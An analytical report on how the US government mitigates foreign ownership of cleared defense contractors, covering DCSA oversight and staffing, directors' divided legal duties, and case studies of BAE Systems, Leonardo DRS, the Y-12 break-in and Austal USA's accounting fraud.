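All 12 groups criticized a center that DCSA created in 2019 to oversee lower-risk facilities remotely. In June 2025, it had 11 civilian employees and 47 contractors for about 5,000 facilities. Regional inspectors said they had to fix problems at facilities the center had overseen. The center does not handle companies under FOCI, so its failings probably affect those companies mainly by taking up the inspectors' time.

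### The dispute over staffing

In 2023 DCSA told the Pentagon that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. It recommended adding 436 people over several years, including 230 industrial security representatives. The agency had 394 industrial security staff that year. By September 2025, the office of the under secretary for intelligence and security had adopted none of the agency's proposals, saying the request lacked data and was not tied closely enough to policy requirements.

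All 12 groups of inspectors said more staff would reduce risk, and 11 generally preferred more staff to a better computer system. Inspectors and their agency have an obvious interest in arguing that they need more staff, but the number of reviews DCSA completes is consistent with their complaint. The Pentagon's objection is also reasonable, since DCSA's estimate of how many violations extra inspectors would find was a projection.

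GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide openly whether to deal with the shortage by adding capacity or accepting more risk. It also asked for better analytical tools for the regions, a full assessment of the remote center, and more consultation with users about the new database. The Pentagon agreed with all four recommendations and described what it would do about the first three.

DCSA was considering inspecting some facilities less often, especially those with no classified material on site. Fewer reviews would then be required, so DCSA would complete a larger share of them even if it did no more inspections. It was also considering giving the military departments more of the work. DCSA planned to conduct 800 to 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal year 2026, up from about 100 at the center the year before, and to test having contractor personnel do some inspection tasks. With these measures,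 DCSA could cover more companies but might miss things that inspectors say they can find only in person.

### Old problems in later audits

Since 1990, the government has improved most in what it knows about foreign ownership. In 2005 headquarters could not count its agreements, but by 2018 it had specialists who studied them. The Pentagon also became more willing to accept criticism, and by April 2018 it had carried out six of the eight recommendations from 2005. One of the six called for a plan to evaluate the FOCI process, and GAO accepted a strategic plan and a set of performance measures as evidence that DSS had carried it out. Those documents show that DSS had a way to judge its work, but not that companies had become safer.

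The government has made less progress on other problems. In 2005 the Pentagon promised that a new information system was nearly ready. DSS began developing another in 2017, and by 2026 users complained that it was slow, often unavailable and poor at identifying trends. Industry representatives said that approval of an update in the system, such as a change of ownership, could take a year. DCSA expected to finish replacing the system in fiscal year 2028. The 2005 and 2018 reports both describe heavy workloads and staff turnover, and there was still a shortage of inspectors in 2026.

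Some apparent progress may come from changes in the rules. In 1996 foreign-owned companies under the strictest agreements were due for an inspection every six months, twice as often as now. The rule on suspending clearances has also softened since 2005, so an auditor today might not count the same six-month gap as a failure.

The worst weakness that auditors found inside companies was the passive directors of 1996. DCSA now offers online training to directors and trustees, but none of the later reports measured how closely they check the company, so it is unclear whether this weakness still exists.

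### Why the audits do not count leaks

Auditors can check the number of inspections against the rules, or the date on an agreement, but they may miss a leak to a foreign owner, especially one made in conversation, because it may leave no record. The companies themselves report most of the known violations, and managers who were secretly helping their owner would be the least likely to report one.

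Even a reliable count of violations would be hard to interpret. If DCSA doubled its inspections, it would probably find more violations, and the system might look worse while it was improving. DCSA completed only 49 reviews in 2021, so a low number of findings would have been weak evidence of compliance.

A better test would compare violations at foreign-owned companies with those at American-owned companies that are of similar size, do similar work and are inspected equally often. DCSA may already have much of the information needed, including the annual compliance reports. The comparison would still miss successful spies, and companies under agreements might report more incidents simply because their agreements require reporting.

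The audits provide even weaker evidence on whether foreign owners directed the companies' work. The 1996 report found that some owners exceeded their passive role under proxy agreements, and that some companies depended on their owners for money. The later audits did not follow up on either finding.

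## Directors' divided duties in law and in practice

The foreign owner nominates outside directors and proxy holders, the company pays them, and DCSA expects them to protect national security. Under state law, they must also serve the company. Both duties usually require the same decisions, because a defense firm that loses its clearance may lose most of its business. They conflict when extra security would cost the company money and the government would not punish it for refusing to pay.

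### The ordinary duties of a director

State law governs the boards of American companies, and lawyers usually start with Delaware law because many large companies are incorporated there. A Delaware director owes a duty of care, which requires informed and reasonably careful decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires acting for the company and its shareholders rather than for personal gain or someone else's benefit.

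According to Verstein, a director picked by one large shareholder still owes loyalty to all the shareholders, must keep the company's confidences from that shareholder, and must tell the board anything relevant that the shareholder reveals. Directors can also inspect the company's records, and a Delaware court described this access as "essentially unfettered".

Corporations can relax these duties only in part. They often waive the duty of care, but Delaware does not let a corporation's charter limit or eliminate the duty of loyalty. The state's supreme court also held in a 1994 takeover case that a corporation cannot sign a contract limiting the duties its directors owe when they sell control of it. The owners of a Delaware limited liability company, however, can waive the duty of loyalty by agreement. A foreign owner could therefore avoid some of the legal difficulty by organizing its American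 business as one.

### Three descriptions of the same job

Suppose a vendor offers the radar company a $20 million encryption system that would protect its classified files slightly better than the one DCSA has already approved. An ordinary Delaware director who thought the system was a waste of money would vote against buying it.

A mitigation agreement might require a different vote. Verstein obtained a 2015 template for a security control agreement (SCA) that purports to preempt, or override, the duties that outside directors owe under state law. Under the template, they may fulfill those duties only "in a manner believed to be in the U.S. national interest". He reports a similar clause in the sample proxy agreement. A 2016 training guide from the Pentagon's Center for Development of Security Excellence went further, describing an outside director as someone who "acts on behalf of the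 US government".

DCSA's public guidance, as it stood in December 2020, gives more weight to the company's interests. Under it, outside directors, proxy holders and trustees should do what they believe is best for the company, as long as it fits with the country's national security concerns. A director following this wording could reject the encryption system if the existing one was good enough.

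Verstein argues that the template could, at least in theory, bind directors to approve a trivial gain in security at outrageous expense. This seems too strong, because the clause depends on what directors believe to be in the national interest, and they could reasonably believe that the country needs a solvent radar supplier. But the template does require them to ask what would benefit the country rather than the company.

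It is also unclear whether outside directors keep their ordinary duties. Verstein mostly describes these duties as preempted, but in a footnote on the wartime Alien Property Custodian he writes that all of today's outside directors keep them. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work*, a 2026 guide from a compliance vendor, also says that directors keep them. It adds that a director's regulatory duty prevails if it conflicts with the ordinary duties, but it cites no legal authority for this.

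### Can an agreement override state law?

A contract alone probably cannot waive directors' duty of loyalty. If the owner and the company cannot waive that duty between themselves, adding the Department of Defense's signature does not obviously give them the power to do so. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so a clause waiving the duty needs a basis in federal law.

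According to Verstein, no statute referred to mitigation agreements, and no regulation did so until 2014. The terms came from a Pentagon manual and from negotiation. One official who negotiated the agreements told him that the "real" template was on the official's own computer, not on the agency's website. Terms made this way look more like a contract than a law. Congress has since mentioned special security agreements (SSAs) in the exemption for allied owners, but that provision concerns access to information, not directors' duties.

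The current manual, which is now a federal regulation, provides a firmer basis. ISI Defense quotes it as requiring directors to use their powers "in a way that ensures that the foreign owner can be effectively separated" from the company's classified work. If a director kept the British group's technicians off a classified network, the group would have a weak case that Delaware law required the director to let them in, however much money their help would have saved. An inside director also cannot use Delaware's rule on access to company records to demand classified files, because federal law makes it a crime to show them to someone without a clearance.

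However, the regulation does not go as far as the template. It requires separation from classified work, and if the existing encryption system already kept the British group out, the $20 million one would not be needed for that purpose. A court would probably let federal law prevail where classified work was at risk, but it might refuse to enforce a clause that removed directors' duty of loyalty in every other decision.

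Courts may rarely have to decide. The radar company's only shareholder, the British group, signed the agreement, so it would struggle to complain that the directors had followed it. A minority shareholder who never signed would have a better case, as might a creditor if the company became insolvent. Verstein thinks contractors seldom sue the government they sell to. He supports his account of the clause with the template's text, not a court ruling. The sample SSA also gives directors some protection by requiring the company to pay their legal costs in advance.

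### The soldier at the checkpoint

Verstein cites one lawsuit to show that a mitigation agreement can change who is legally responsible for a company's acts, but the court's documents describe nearly the opposite of what he reports. He writes that a foreign owner escaped liability for its American contractor's wrongdoing because the court accepted the agreement as proof that the owner had too little influence.

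In June 2005, an American soldier named Khadim Alkanani was returning to a base in Baghdad when a security guard shot him in the foot, disabling him permanently. The guard worked for Aegis Defence Services Limited, a British company with a US Army contract. Alkanani sued the company and its Virginia subsidiary, Aegis Defense Services LLC, which recruited Americans for the parent and checked their backgrounds. The parent owned about 99 percent of the subsidiary. They shared two directors but had separate offices and payrolls.

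The court first ruled on whether the subsidiary was liable for the actions of the parent's guard. Alkanani argued that the two companies were really one business, that the subsidiary had taken over the parent's liabilities, or that one had acted as the other's agent. Magistrate Judge Alan Kay rejected all three arguments in a report, and Alkanani did not object. In September 2013, Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia adopted the report in a three-page order, *Alkanani v. Aegis Defense Services, LLC*.

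The order does not mention a mitigation agreement. Verstein cites the ninth page of the published decision, so he is probably relying on Kay's longer report, which may have treated the agreement as evidence that the companies were separate. Even if it did, the agreement would have helped the subsidiary, not the foreign owner.

Six months later, in a second opinion, *Alkanani v. Aegis Defense Services, LLC*, Jackson (2014) ruled for the parent for a different reason, holding that the court had no jurisdiction over it. The parent's staff had made 48 trips to the Washington area to meet American officials or visit the Iraqi embassy, but under the court's rules, dealings with the federal government do not count as local business. The parent had negotiated the Army contract in Virginia and signed it in Britain.

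The case therefore gives little support to the idea that an agreement shields an owner, and it does not address whom the directors serve. The idea is still plausible, because a company in a similar case could offer its agreement as evidence of separation. If courts accepted the signed agreement alone as sufficient evidence, companies would be protected from lawsuits even if their directors never enforced it.

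### How many boards, and who controls them

Verstein interviewed lawyers, officials, consultants, executives and directors for his study, but he calls his results "just a peek inside of a very black box". The government refused his records requests for the names of the companies and their directors, arguing that spies and terrorists could use the information. Companies disclosed little themselves, and he found only 32 securities filings, from seven companies, that clearly mentioned mitigation.

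The Defense Security Service sent Verstein totals in August 2015. It counted 393 companies under SCAs, SSAs or proxy agreements, not including those that needed only a board resolution. Of these, 76 had proxy holders, and the other 317 had both inside and outside directors. The proxy companies were 19 percent of the total, as Verstein's chart shows, although he writes "nearly a quarter" in the text.

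The same chart shows government-approved directors in full control of the board at those 19 percent, in the majority at another 68 percent, and in the minority at 13 percent. The 68 percent figure may be too high, because the records he cites count agreements by type, and he seems to have inferred who controlled each board from the type of agreement. An SSA guarantees that outside directors outnumber inside directors, but not that they make up a majority of the whole board, as with the radar company's board of seven.

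Later figures are hard to compare with these. GAO counted about 630 facilities in 2017, but a company can have several. Tzinova's 2024 estimate of 170 to 176 companies is less than half of Verstein's total, and it is unclear whether the number fell or she counted differently. ISI Defense puts DCSA's FOCI caseload at roughly 2,000 a year, but that presumably includes reviews that never led to an agreement. Some frequent buyers also negotiate one SSA to cover their future acquisitions, so the number of businesses covered may grow even if the number of agreements does not.

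Verstein also found a comparison of inspection results by type of owner, which the audits lacked. In fiscal year 2014, 19 percent of companies under FOCI earned a "commendable" rating, compared with 17 percent of the whole defense industry in fiscal year 2012. But in a 2011 Pentagon report, 1.7 percent of companies under FOCI had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 0.7 percent of the others.

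Neither comparison is strong evidence about the directors. The first uses figures from two different years. In the second, companies under FOCI may have done worse because inspectors looked at them more closely or because they had more rules to break. Verstein adds that good results could come from frequent inspections, or from careful companies being more willing to accept an agreement.

### Directors who are hard to remove

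Shareholders can usually vote out a bad director. Under a mitigation agreement, the owner needs the government's cooperation to remove an outside director, and often a serious reason (see the section on proxy agreements). Verstein claims that in practice owners never remove outside directors. His main evidence is the account of a former senior official of the Defense Security Service, who knew of no removal during five years there. The official said a company would need to argue its case in writing and ideally show conduct that harmed both the business and national security, "like literally never showing up to a board meeting".

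Someone in that position would probably have heard about most removals, so this is good evidence that they were rare in those years. It does not cover other periods, or directors who resigned under pressure. Some public support comes from Allison Transmission, a vehicle parts maker, which warned investors in a 2012 securities filing about the barriers to removing an outside director. However, companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings.

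Verstein's interviewees agreed that outside directors and proxy holders often kept their seats despite poor performance, and one advised companies to treat proxy holders as "lifetime appointments". Companies chose retired admirals and generals because they expected the government to approve them, but few of these officers had business experience. One could not use a laptop, and another spoke in a private jargon that only his longtime assistant could translate.

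Interviews like these can show how insiders see the system and reveal practices that no public document describes. They are most convincing when someone admits something awkward for their own side, as the official with the private template did. They cannot show how common a problem is. Verstein says only that his interviews were "numerous", and he withheld most names even though only some people spoke off the record, so readers cannot tell whether a complaint about an admiral came from a neutral colleague or from an executive whose plans the admiral had blocked. The anecdotes also do not show how well these men protected secrets. An officer who cannot use a laptop might still be good at questioning engineers about a foreign visit, though he would be a poor judge of a plan to separate two computer networks.

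Secure directors may also make life easier for the executives they supervise. In *Scheidt v. DRS Technologies*, a 2012 New Jersey case that Verstein discusses, a plaintiff alleged that a defense company's managers had favored a foreign buyer because it would be an absentee owner that could not easily fire them. The court disagreed, partly because the existing directors had prior ties to the company and could not have become outside directors. Verstein replies that the executives could still have stayed on as managers, which suggests a plausible motive but does not prove that anyone acted on it.

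### Former officials on the boards

Many outside directors used to work for the agency that approves them. Verstein reports that a recent director of the Defense Security Service sat on three of these boards, and that some people sat on ten or more. Most earned a five-figure fee, but one former official told him that some seats might pay $200,000. GAO's 1996 report described one director who received $50,000 for eight days' work a year.

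Verstein argues that the system invites a cozy relationship between officials and companies. Officials who expect to want a board seat may go easy on the companies that could offer one. Once they have a seat, their former colleagues may trust them too readily. He also repeats a suggestion that the rules make foreign firms reward friendly officials with jobs after they leave government, as American contractors do voluntarily.

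His discussion includes no case in which an official favored a company and then received a seat from it. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since the job requires a clearance and knowledge of security rules, and retired officials have both. But outsiders could not detect a corrupt appointment, because the government does not publish the directors' names.

The Justice Department faced a similar problem with corporate monitors, the outsiders it has companies hire to oversee them after misconduct. According to Verstein, federal prosecutor Chris Christie demanded that one company hire former attorney general John Ashcroft for at least $1.5 million a month. After congressional hearings, the department barred prosecutors from choosing or vetoing monitors on their own. A committee now considers the candidates, a senior office approves them, and the government offers the company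 three names where practical.

The Defense Security Service had no such committee and kept its own veto. It told Verstein that it never proposed candidates. If so, that would limit its ability to place its friends, but a company can still guess which candidates the agency would like.

### The argument for secure tenure

Verstein says that directors are too secure to have to do good work, but also that they may defer to owners because they want seats on other boards. Both can be true, since an owner that cannot dismiss a director can still recommend a compliant one to other companies. But the two problems need different remedies, because making directors easier to remove would help with the first and make the second worse.

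Shareholders normally control directors by threatening to replace them. The argument for secure tenure is that a foreign owner could use that threat to get access to classified work. If the British group could dismiss anyone who refused its engineers a visit, the other directors would soon learn to approve visits. The Defense Security Service was suspicious of removal requests for this reason. The owner also knows the terms before it buys and can offer a lower price to allow for the risk of weak directors, while the public has no similar way to protect itself against a leak.

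This argument supports protecting directors from the owner, but not from everyone. A director who never reads the visit reports is bad for both the company and national security. DCSA can withdraw its approval of such a director, but an official may hesitate when the director is a respected former colleague.

Verstein suggests paying directors partly in the American company's shares, so that they would lose money if the company lost its contracts over a leak. But many subsidiaries have no shares of their own to give. Directors with shares would also lose money by reporting a violation that DCSA had not noticed, so the shares could encourage them to hide violations as well as to prevent them.

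Fixed terms might work better if an independent panel like the Justice Department's, rather than the owner or the other directors, decided on reappointments. A weak director would then leave eventually, and the owner would gain no power to punish a strict one. But the panel would still get much of its evidence about a director's performance from the owner and the company's managers, who might describe strictness as incompetence.

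## The experience of BAE Systems Inc., Leonardo DRS and firms that failed

The government withholds the names of the directors it approves, but some companies, including BAE Systems Inc. and Leonardo DRS, publish them. Leonardo DRS also has public shareholders, so it has to explain every year who controls it. The two companies' disclosures show how mitigation agreements work at large contractors that still supply the Pentagon.

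Two other foreign-owned contractors got into serious trouble. In 2012, protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons site while a subsidiary of the security company G4S was guarding it. The shipbuilder Austal USA pleaded guilty to fraud in 2024.

### BAE Systems Inc.

BAE Systems Inc. belongs to BAE Systems plc, a British defense group in which the British government holds a special share. The American company has a special security agreement (SSA) with its parent and the US government. In a June 2024 announcement, BAE Systems said that the outside directors help oversee compliance with American security and export rules. The agreement lets the company supply the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other national security customers.

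The board's recent chairs had all held high public office. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, joined the board in May 2010 and chaired it from April 2012 to December 2021, according to BAE Systems. Kelly Ayotte, a former senator, succeeded him. BAE Systems' *Outside Directors* lists the next chair as Jonathan Greenert, a retired admiral who led the Navy from 2011 to 2015 and joined the board in April 2016.

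Greenert joined the board of a Pentagon supplier about seven months after he stopped running the Navy. Verstein worried that such moves could make serving officials too lenient with companies that might later hire them. But a former Navy chief would also understand better than most people how much damage a leak about a warship could do.

The SSA bars the British parent's representatives on the board from seeing classified information, so the parent's executives must answer to their shareholders for American programs whose details they may not know. The executives can judge the business by its profits and budgets, but they depend on cleared Americans to notice trouble inside a classified program.

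In 2010 the parent, BAE Systems plc, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy charges that included making false statements to the US government. The conviction applied only to the parent, and the American company was still operating under an SSA in 2021 and 2024. One could see this as a success for insulation, since the government could punish the owner and keep the supplier. It is also a little uncomfortable, because an SSA relies partly on the owner's promises.

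BAE's public statements can't settle which view is right. A company has no reason to announce a security violation or a vote that its outside directors lost. The statements show that the arrangement has lasted and that the government still buys from the company, but not whether the directors have ever had to stop the parent from doing something.

### How Leonardo DRS came to have a proxy agreement

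Finmeccanica, the Italian group now called Leonardo, completed its purchase of the American defense electronics company DRS Technologies in October 2008. It paid $81 a share in cash, and the deal valued DRS at $5.2 billion including debt, according to Field Technologies Magazine's *Finmeccanica Completes Acquisition Of DRS Technologies For $5.2 Billion* (2008). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Finmeccanica to acquire DRS for $5.2 billion (euro 3.4 billion)* reported that the two companies had planned to propose an SSA with a board made up mostly of cleared US citizens.

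DRS now has a proxy agreement instead of an SSA. Its annual report for 2021 already listed failure to comply with the agreement as a business risk (Leonardo DRS, 2021). It is unconfirmed when the company adopted the agreement and whether the SSA ever took effect.

The Italian state's stake in Leonardo is probably one reason DRS has a proxy agreement instead of the less strict special security agreement (SSA). According to Leonardo DRS's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the state has about 30.2 percent of Leonardo's votes, and some American regulators treat DRS as controlled by a foreign government. The state's indirect financial stake in DRS is only about 22 percent, because Leonardo owns about 71 percent of DRS. Even so, DRS would probably need both a waiver and a national interest determination to receive proscribed information under an SSA, and it needs neither under a proxy agreement.

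DRS became a listed company through a merger. In June 2022 it agreed to combine with RADA Electronic Industries, an Israeli defense company traded on Nasdaq. RADA's investors would receive 19.5 percent of DRS, according to the merger terms RADA set out. Leonardo, until then the sole owner, would keep the other 80.5 percent, according to *S&C Advises Leonardo DRS in Merger with RADA Electronic Industries* by Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised DRS.

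The deal gave Leonardo the right to have DRS register more of its shares for public sale. Leonardo's side used that right in November 2023, and by March 2026 its stake was 71.3 percent.

The current proxy agreement dates from March 2025 and expires in March 2030. It would end sooner if Leonardo's American holding company owned less than half of DRS's shares and DCSA decided that DRS no longer needed mitigation. Leonardo would have to sell about 57 million more shares for its stake to fall that far. Even then, it might have enough influence over DRS for DCSA to ask for another instrument, as happened when SFA's sister company moved from an SSA to a security control agreement (SCA) after listing its shares.

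### Who holds power at Leonardo DRS

Leonardo DRS's *Proxy Statement* (2026) named nine candidates for the nine board seats at the May 2026 annual meeting. Five were proxy holders, one was the chief executive, and three were independent directors with experience in aerospace, finance or technology. Their election was almost certain because they had no rivals and the proxy holders vote Leonardo's 71.3 percent stake.

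All five proxy holders have held senior government posts. Frances Townsend, who chairs the board, advised President George W. Bush on homeland security. George Casey was the Army's chief of staff, and Kenneth Krieg ran the Pentagon's purchasing. The other two are a former science chief at the Department of Homeland Security and a former head of the federal commodities regulator. Four of the five have also had substantial business careers, so this board does not fit the complaint that companies fill these seats with officers who know nothing about business.

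The company's filings divide the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | Proxy holders and board | Leonardo and its holding company |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy holders | Elect them as directors | Appoint them, subject to DCSA's approval |
| Other four directors | Nominate and elect them; can remove them after consulting the owner | Propose the candidates |
| Dividends | Decide | Must be consulted first |
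| Large purchases, sales and mergers | Negotiate and propose | Must approve |
| Debt above a target set in the operating plan | Propose | Must approve, except for everyday working capital |
| New classes of stock, delisting, a change of auditor | Propose | Must approve |

The company's chief executive is one of the "other four" directors, so Leonardo may have some influence over whether the chief executive has a board seat. The board itself appointed the current chief executive, John Baylouny, who had been chief operating officer since 2018 and took over in January 2026.

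The proxy holders need Leonardo's approval for a purchase or sale outside the ordinary course of business if it is worth more than 2 percent of the previous year's revenue, or if such deals together exceed 5 percent in a year. DRS had revenue of about $3.65 billion in 2025, so the thresholds for 2026 are roughly $73 million and $182 million. The board could therefore buy a sensor company for $50 million without asking Leonardo, but not one for $100 million.

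### How far the signed agreement departs from the template

The DRS agreement shows how much DCSA may change its standard terms for a particular company. Some changes help the owner. Leonardo's holding company fills vacant proxy holِder seats itself, while the template only lets the owner veto a nominee. It can also block large purchases, which the template does not mention. Other changes give the proxy holders more freedom. The template requires the owner's consent to sell any "capital assets or business", but DRS can make smaller sales without it.

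The five proxy holders at DRS serve staggered three-year terms, with one ending in March 2027, two in March 2028 and two in March 2029. Leonardo could therefore replace a majority of them by April 2028, as long as DCSA approved the new people. Under the template, proxy holders serve for five years or the life of the agreement, so Leonardo decides more often whether to keep the ones at DRS.

This looks like the system of fixed terms that might keep directors from becoming complacent, but the owner, not an independent panel, decides who returns. Leonardo seems to have rarely used this power to bring in new people. Townsend and Krieg have both been directors since 2009, and their present terms run until March 2028, almost 19 years after they joined. The filings fit several explanations. Leonardo may think the two have managed its investment well, or it may never have tried to remove them because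 it expects DCSA to object. They may also have learned to avoid decisions Leonardo dislikes.

### What public shareholders get

Minority investors in an ordinary company with a majority owner mainly fear that the owner might use its control to benefit itself, for example by making the company buy overpriced parts from one of its other businesses. That should be harder at DRS, where outside investors own 28.7 percent and people with no ties to the majority owner vote that owner's shares.

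DRS trades little with Leonardo's other businesses. In 2025 it sold them $29 million of goods and services, about 0.8 percent of its revenue, and bought $7 million from them. A board committee reviews transactions above $120,000 with Leonardo, though it approves some ordinary ones in advance and confirms them later. Two of the committee's three members are proxy holders. DRS chose to have a majority of independent directors, which Nasdaq's rules do not require of a company with a controlling shareholder.

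Public shareholders, however, have very little power over the proxy holders. If the proxy holders spent too much on security or turned down a profitable sale, outside investors could complain or sell their shares but could not outvote the proxy holders. They would also have to accept Leonardo's veto over a large merger, even if every director supported the merger.

Leonardo DRS says its proxy holders must protect the stockholders' legitimate economic interests and act consistently with their fiduciary duties, the legal duties they owe as directors. This account bears on the dispute over whether a mitigation agreement replaces state corporate law, and it is much closer to DCSA's public guidance than to the template clause that Verstein found. It suggests that a company with public investors expects the ordinary duties to continue, although a company's summary would not bind a court.

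### Evidence on research and compliance

DRS also offers some evidence on whether a foreign owner has starved an American company of research. In addition to the research its customers pay for, DRS spent the following amounts of its own:

| Year | Revenue ($ millions) | Company-funded research ($ millions) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,826 | 82 | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 3,234 | 92 | 2.8% |
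| 2025 | 3,648 | 129 | 3.5% |

DRS's research spending rose by 40 percent in 2025, while its revenue grew by 13 percent. If Leonardo wanted to cut research to collect larger dividends, it did not succeed. But Leonardo may have wanted the increase as much as the proxy holders did, since a majority owner gains from better products. DRS can also generally recover the cost through its government contracts, so research takes less out of its profit. The filings describe no year in which Leonardo demanded a cut and the proxy holders refused, which would be stronger evidence that the proxy holders can resist the owner.

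DRS admits in its annual report that audits "have at times" found that it did not strictly follow its proxy agreement or other security requirements, but says the government has never penalized it for this.

DRS doesn't describe the violations, which could be late paperwork, unapproved visits or something worse. Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so they have a reason to mention violations but little reason to explain them. DRS wasn't penalized, which suggests that the violations were minor or that it corrected them quickly. But officials might also hesitate to punish DRS because it supplies the electric propulsion for an important Navy program, the new Columbia-class submarines.

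### The break-in at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three activists opposed to nuclear weapons broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The guards worked for WSI Oak Ridge, also known as Wackenhut Services and G4S Government Solutions. The company had protected the site since 2000 and had about 500 guards there, according to Oak Ridge Today. Another company, B&W Y-12, managed the site for the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy.

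In September, federal officials recommended ending the guard company's contract (Oak Ridge Today, *Federal officials recommend WSI contract termination, extend B&W Y-12 contract*, 2012). They wanted B&W to take direct responsibility for the guards as soon as it could. B&W did so after a four-week transition, and 560 employees transferred to it (Huotari, *B&W Y-12 takes over guard force, hires 560 WSI workers*, 2012).

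It is unconfirmed which mitigation agreement, if any, covered the guard company at the time, so Y-12 is not a known failure of a proxy agreement or an SSA. It was also not the kind of failure that either agreement mainly exists to prevent. The intruders were protesters, not agents of the owner, and there is no public sign that G4S wanted the site poorly guarded or told anyone to guard it badly.

The agreement could still have mattered indirectly, by keeping an experienced parent company away from a subsidiary that needed help. G4S, a security company, presumably knew a good deal about supervising guards, but under a proxy agreement it could not have sent its own managers to check on the guards at Y-12. Under an SSA, its representatives could have asked the board about training and staffing, but not about classified plans for defending the site.

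It is unclear whether the parent would have used better access well. *Department of Energy Must Address Security Concerns at Oak Ridge Nuclear Lab*, by the watchdog group POGO, points to an earlier failure at the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In 2007 Wackenhut denied that its guards there had been sleeping on duty, until someone confronted the company with a video. POGO campaigns on such issues and chose a damaging example, but the example suggests that the wider company had trouble supervising guards even at a commercial power plant.

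The way B&W replaced the guard company points to another explanation, which is split responsibility. B&W offered the unionized guards jobs on their existing pay and benefits, but required an evaluation of the non-union staff who supervised and supported them. It probably would not have promised to keep the guards if it had thought they were the main problem. Before the break-in, one company ran the site while another guarded it, and federal officials responded by putting both jobs under one company. Splitting these jobs can weaken security whoever owns the companies.

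The federal government's own supervision also came under scrutiny in March 2013, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the failure, *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013). The break-in happened even though the Department of Energy had no legal barrier between itself and the guards, which makes it harder to believe that giving the foreign parent access also would have prevented it. The timing doesn't point clearly to the owner either. The guard company had started work at Y-12 two years before a Danish company bought Wackenhut in 2002, and the break-in came ten years after the purchase.

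### The fraud at Austal USA

Austal USA, owned by the Australian shipbuilder Austal Limited, builds ships for the Navy and Coast Guard in Mobile, Alabama. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Shipbuilder Pleads Guilty to Financial Accounting Fraud Scheme*, Austal USA pleaded guilty in August 2024 to securities fraud and to obstructing an audit by the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which examines contractors' finances for the Pentagon. It agreed to pay $24 million.

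Austal USA's accounting fraud ran from 2013 to July 2016 and depended on the estimate at completion, a forecast of a ship's total cost. Suppose the Navy will pay $400 million for a ship. If the shipyard forecasts a cost of $360 million, it can report part of a $40 million profit during construction. If it actually expects a cost of $420 million, it should report a loss. According to gCaptain's *Austal USA Pleads Guilty to Accounting Fraud*, Austal USA kept the forecasts for several Littoral Combat Ships artificially low, which inflated both its own profits and its Australian parent's earnings.

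The parent's shares fell sharply when the higher costs became public, and the parent wrote down more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Men Indicted in Multimillion-Dollar Accounting Fraud Scheme at U.S. Navy Shipbuilder*. Prosecutors charged three former executives of the American company, including its former chief executive, Craig Perciavalle. The American company's guilty plea is separate from these charges and does not prove that any particular person committed a crime.

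As with Y-12, it remains unconfirmed which agreement covered Austal USA during the fraud. The false figures misled the parent's investors and the write-down hurt the parent, so this does not look like a foreign owner exploiting an American company. The parent may still have been partly to blame. Austal had earlier settled an investigation by Australia's securities regulator, and a director of the parent said it had made "numerous governance changes", as Breaking Defense (2024) reported.

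The claim that insulation weakened supervision is more plausible for Austal USA than for Y-12. A parent usually catches a subsidiary's false accounts by sending in its own finance staff and auditors. The Defense Security Service's 2016 guide to shared operations advised companies to limit the owner's part in internal audits and to mask details in financial reports. If Austal USA had followed similar rules, its managers could have hidden a bad forecast more easily. But the guide appeared in the last year of the fraud, and nobody has shown that Austal USA withheld information from its parent on security grounds.

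The total expected cost of a ship is also probably less sensitive than the design of its weapons. Under a special security agreement (SSA), the owner's directors can see budgets and question managers, so they could probably have asked why the forecasts looked so good. A proxy agreement would have limited the owner to written questions and approved reports, and the case for blaming its insulation from the subsidiary would be much stronger.

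Austal USA obstructed the Pentagon's auditors even though no mitigation agreement restricted their access. Managers willing to mislead those auditors might have treated the foreign parent's auditors the same way, even if the parent had had complete access.

If outside directors or proxy holders sat on the board during those years, they were better placed than the parent to ask about the forecasts, because security rules would not have stopped them from questioning an engineer or visiting the shipyard. But DCSA's predecessor chose such people mainly to protect secrets, and an expert in counterintelligence might not recognize a false cost forecast. The case supports the agency's later decision, in 2018, to look for business skill as well.

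The company did not start disciplining the employees involved until more than two years after it learned of the government's investigation, according to prosecutors quoted in WorkBoat's *Austal pleads guilty, agrees to $24 million to settle fraud charges*. The Justice Department calculated an appropriate penalty of $73.57 million under the sentencing guidelines, about three times what the company agreed to pay.

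Austal USA settled a separate claim that it had knowingly supplied the Navy with parts that did not meet requirements, as Marine Link's *Austal USA Pleads Guilty to Fraud Scheme* (2024) reported. Such parts can harm a military program as much as an owner's interference can, but a security committee that watches only for leaks and foreign influence has little reason to look for them.

### Why an absence of known leaks proves little

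None of these four companies is publicly known to have leaked classified information to its foreign owner. That is mildly encouraging, but its value as evidence depends on how often such leaks become public.

Y-12 and Austal USA became scandals for reasons that would not apply to most leaks. Protesters usually want people to know what they have done, and a listed company eventually has to report its losses. If an engineer at the radar company described a classified antenna to a colleague at the British group, both would want to keep the disclosure secret. If the government learned of it, it might classify the case to avoid revealing how it found out.

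Suppose there had been five leaks to foreign owners, each with the same independent chance of becoming public. The chance that all five stayed hidden would be about 3 percent if half of all leaks became public, but 59 percent if one in ten did.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that no leaks and exactly five leaks are equally likely. If half of all leaks become public, hearing of none should raise their confidence that there were no leaks from 50 to 97 percent. If one in ten becomes public, it should rise only to 63 percent. These numbers are invented. Nobody outside the government knows the real rate of discovery, and officials may not know it either, because they can't count the leaks they have missed.

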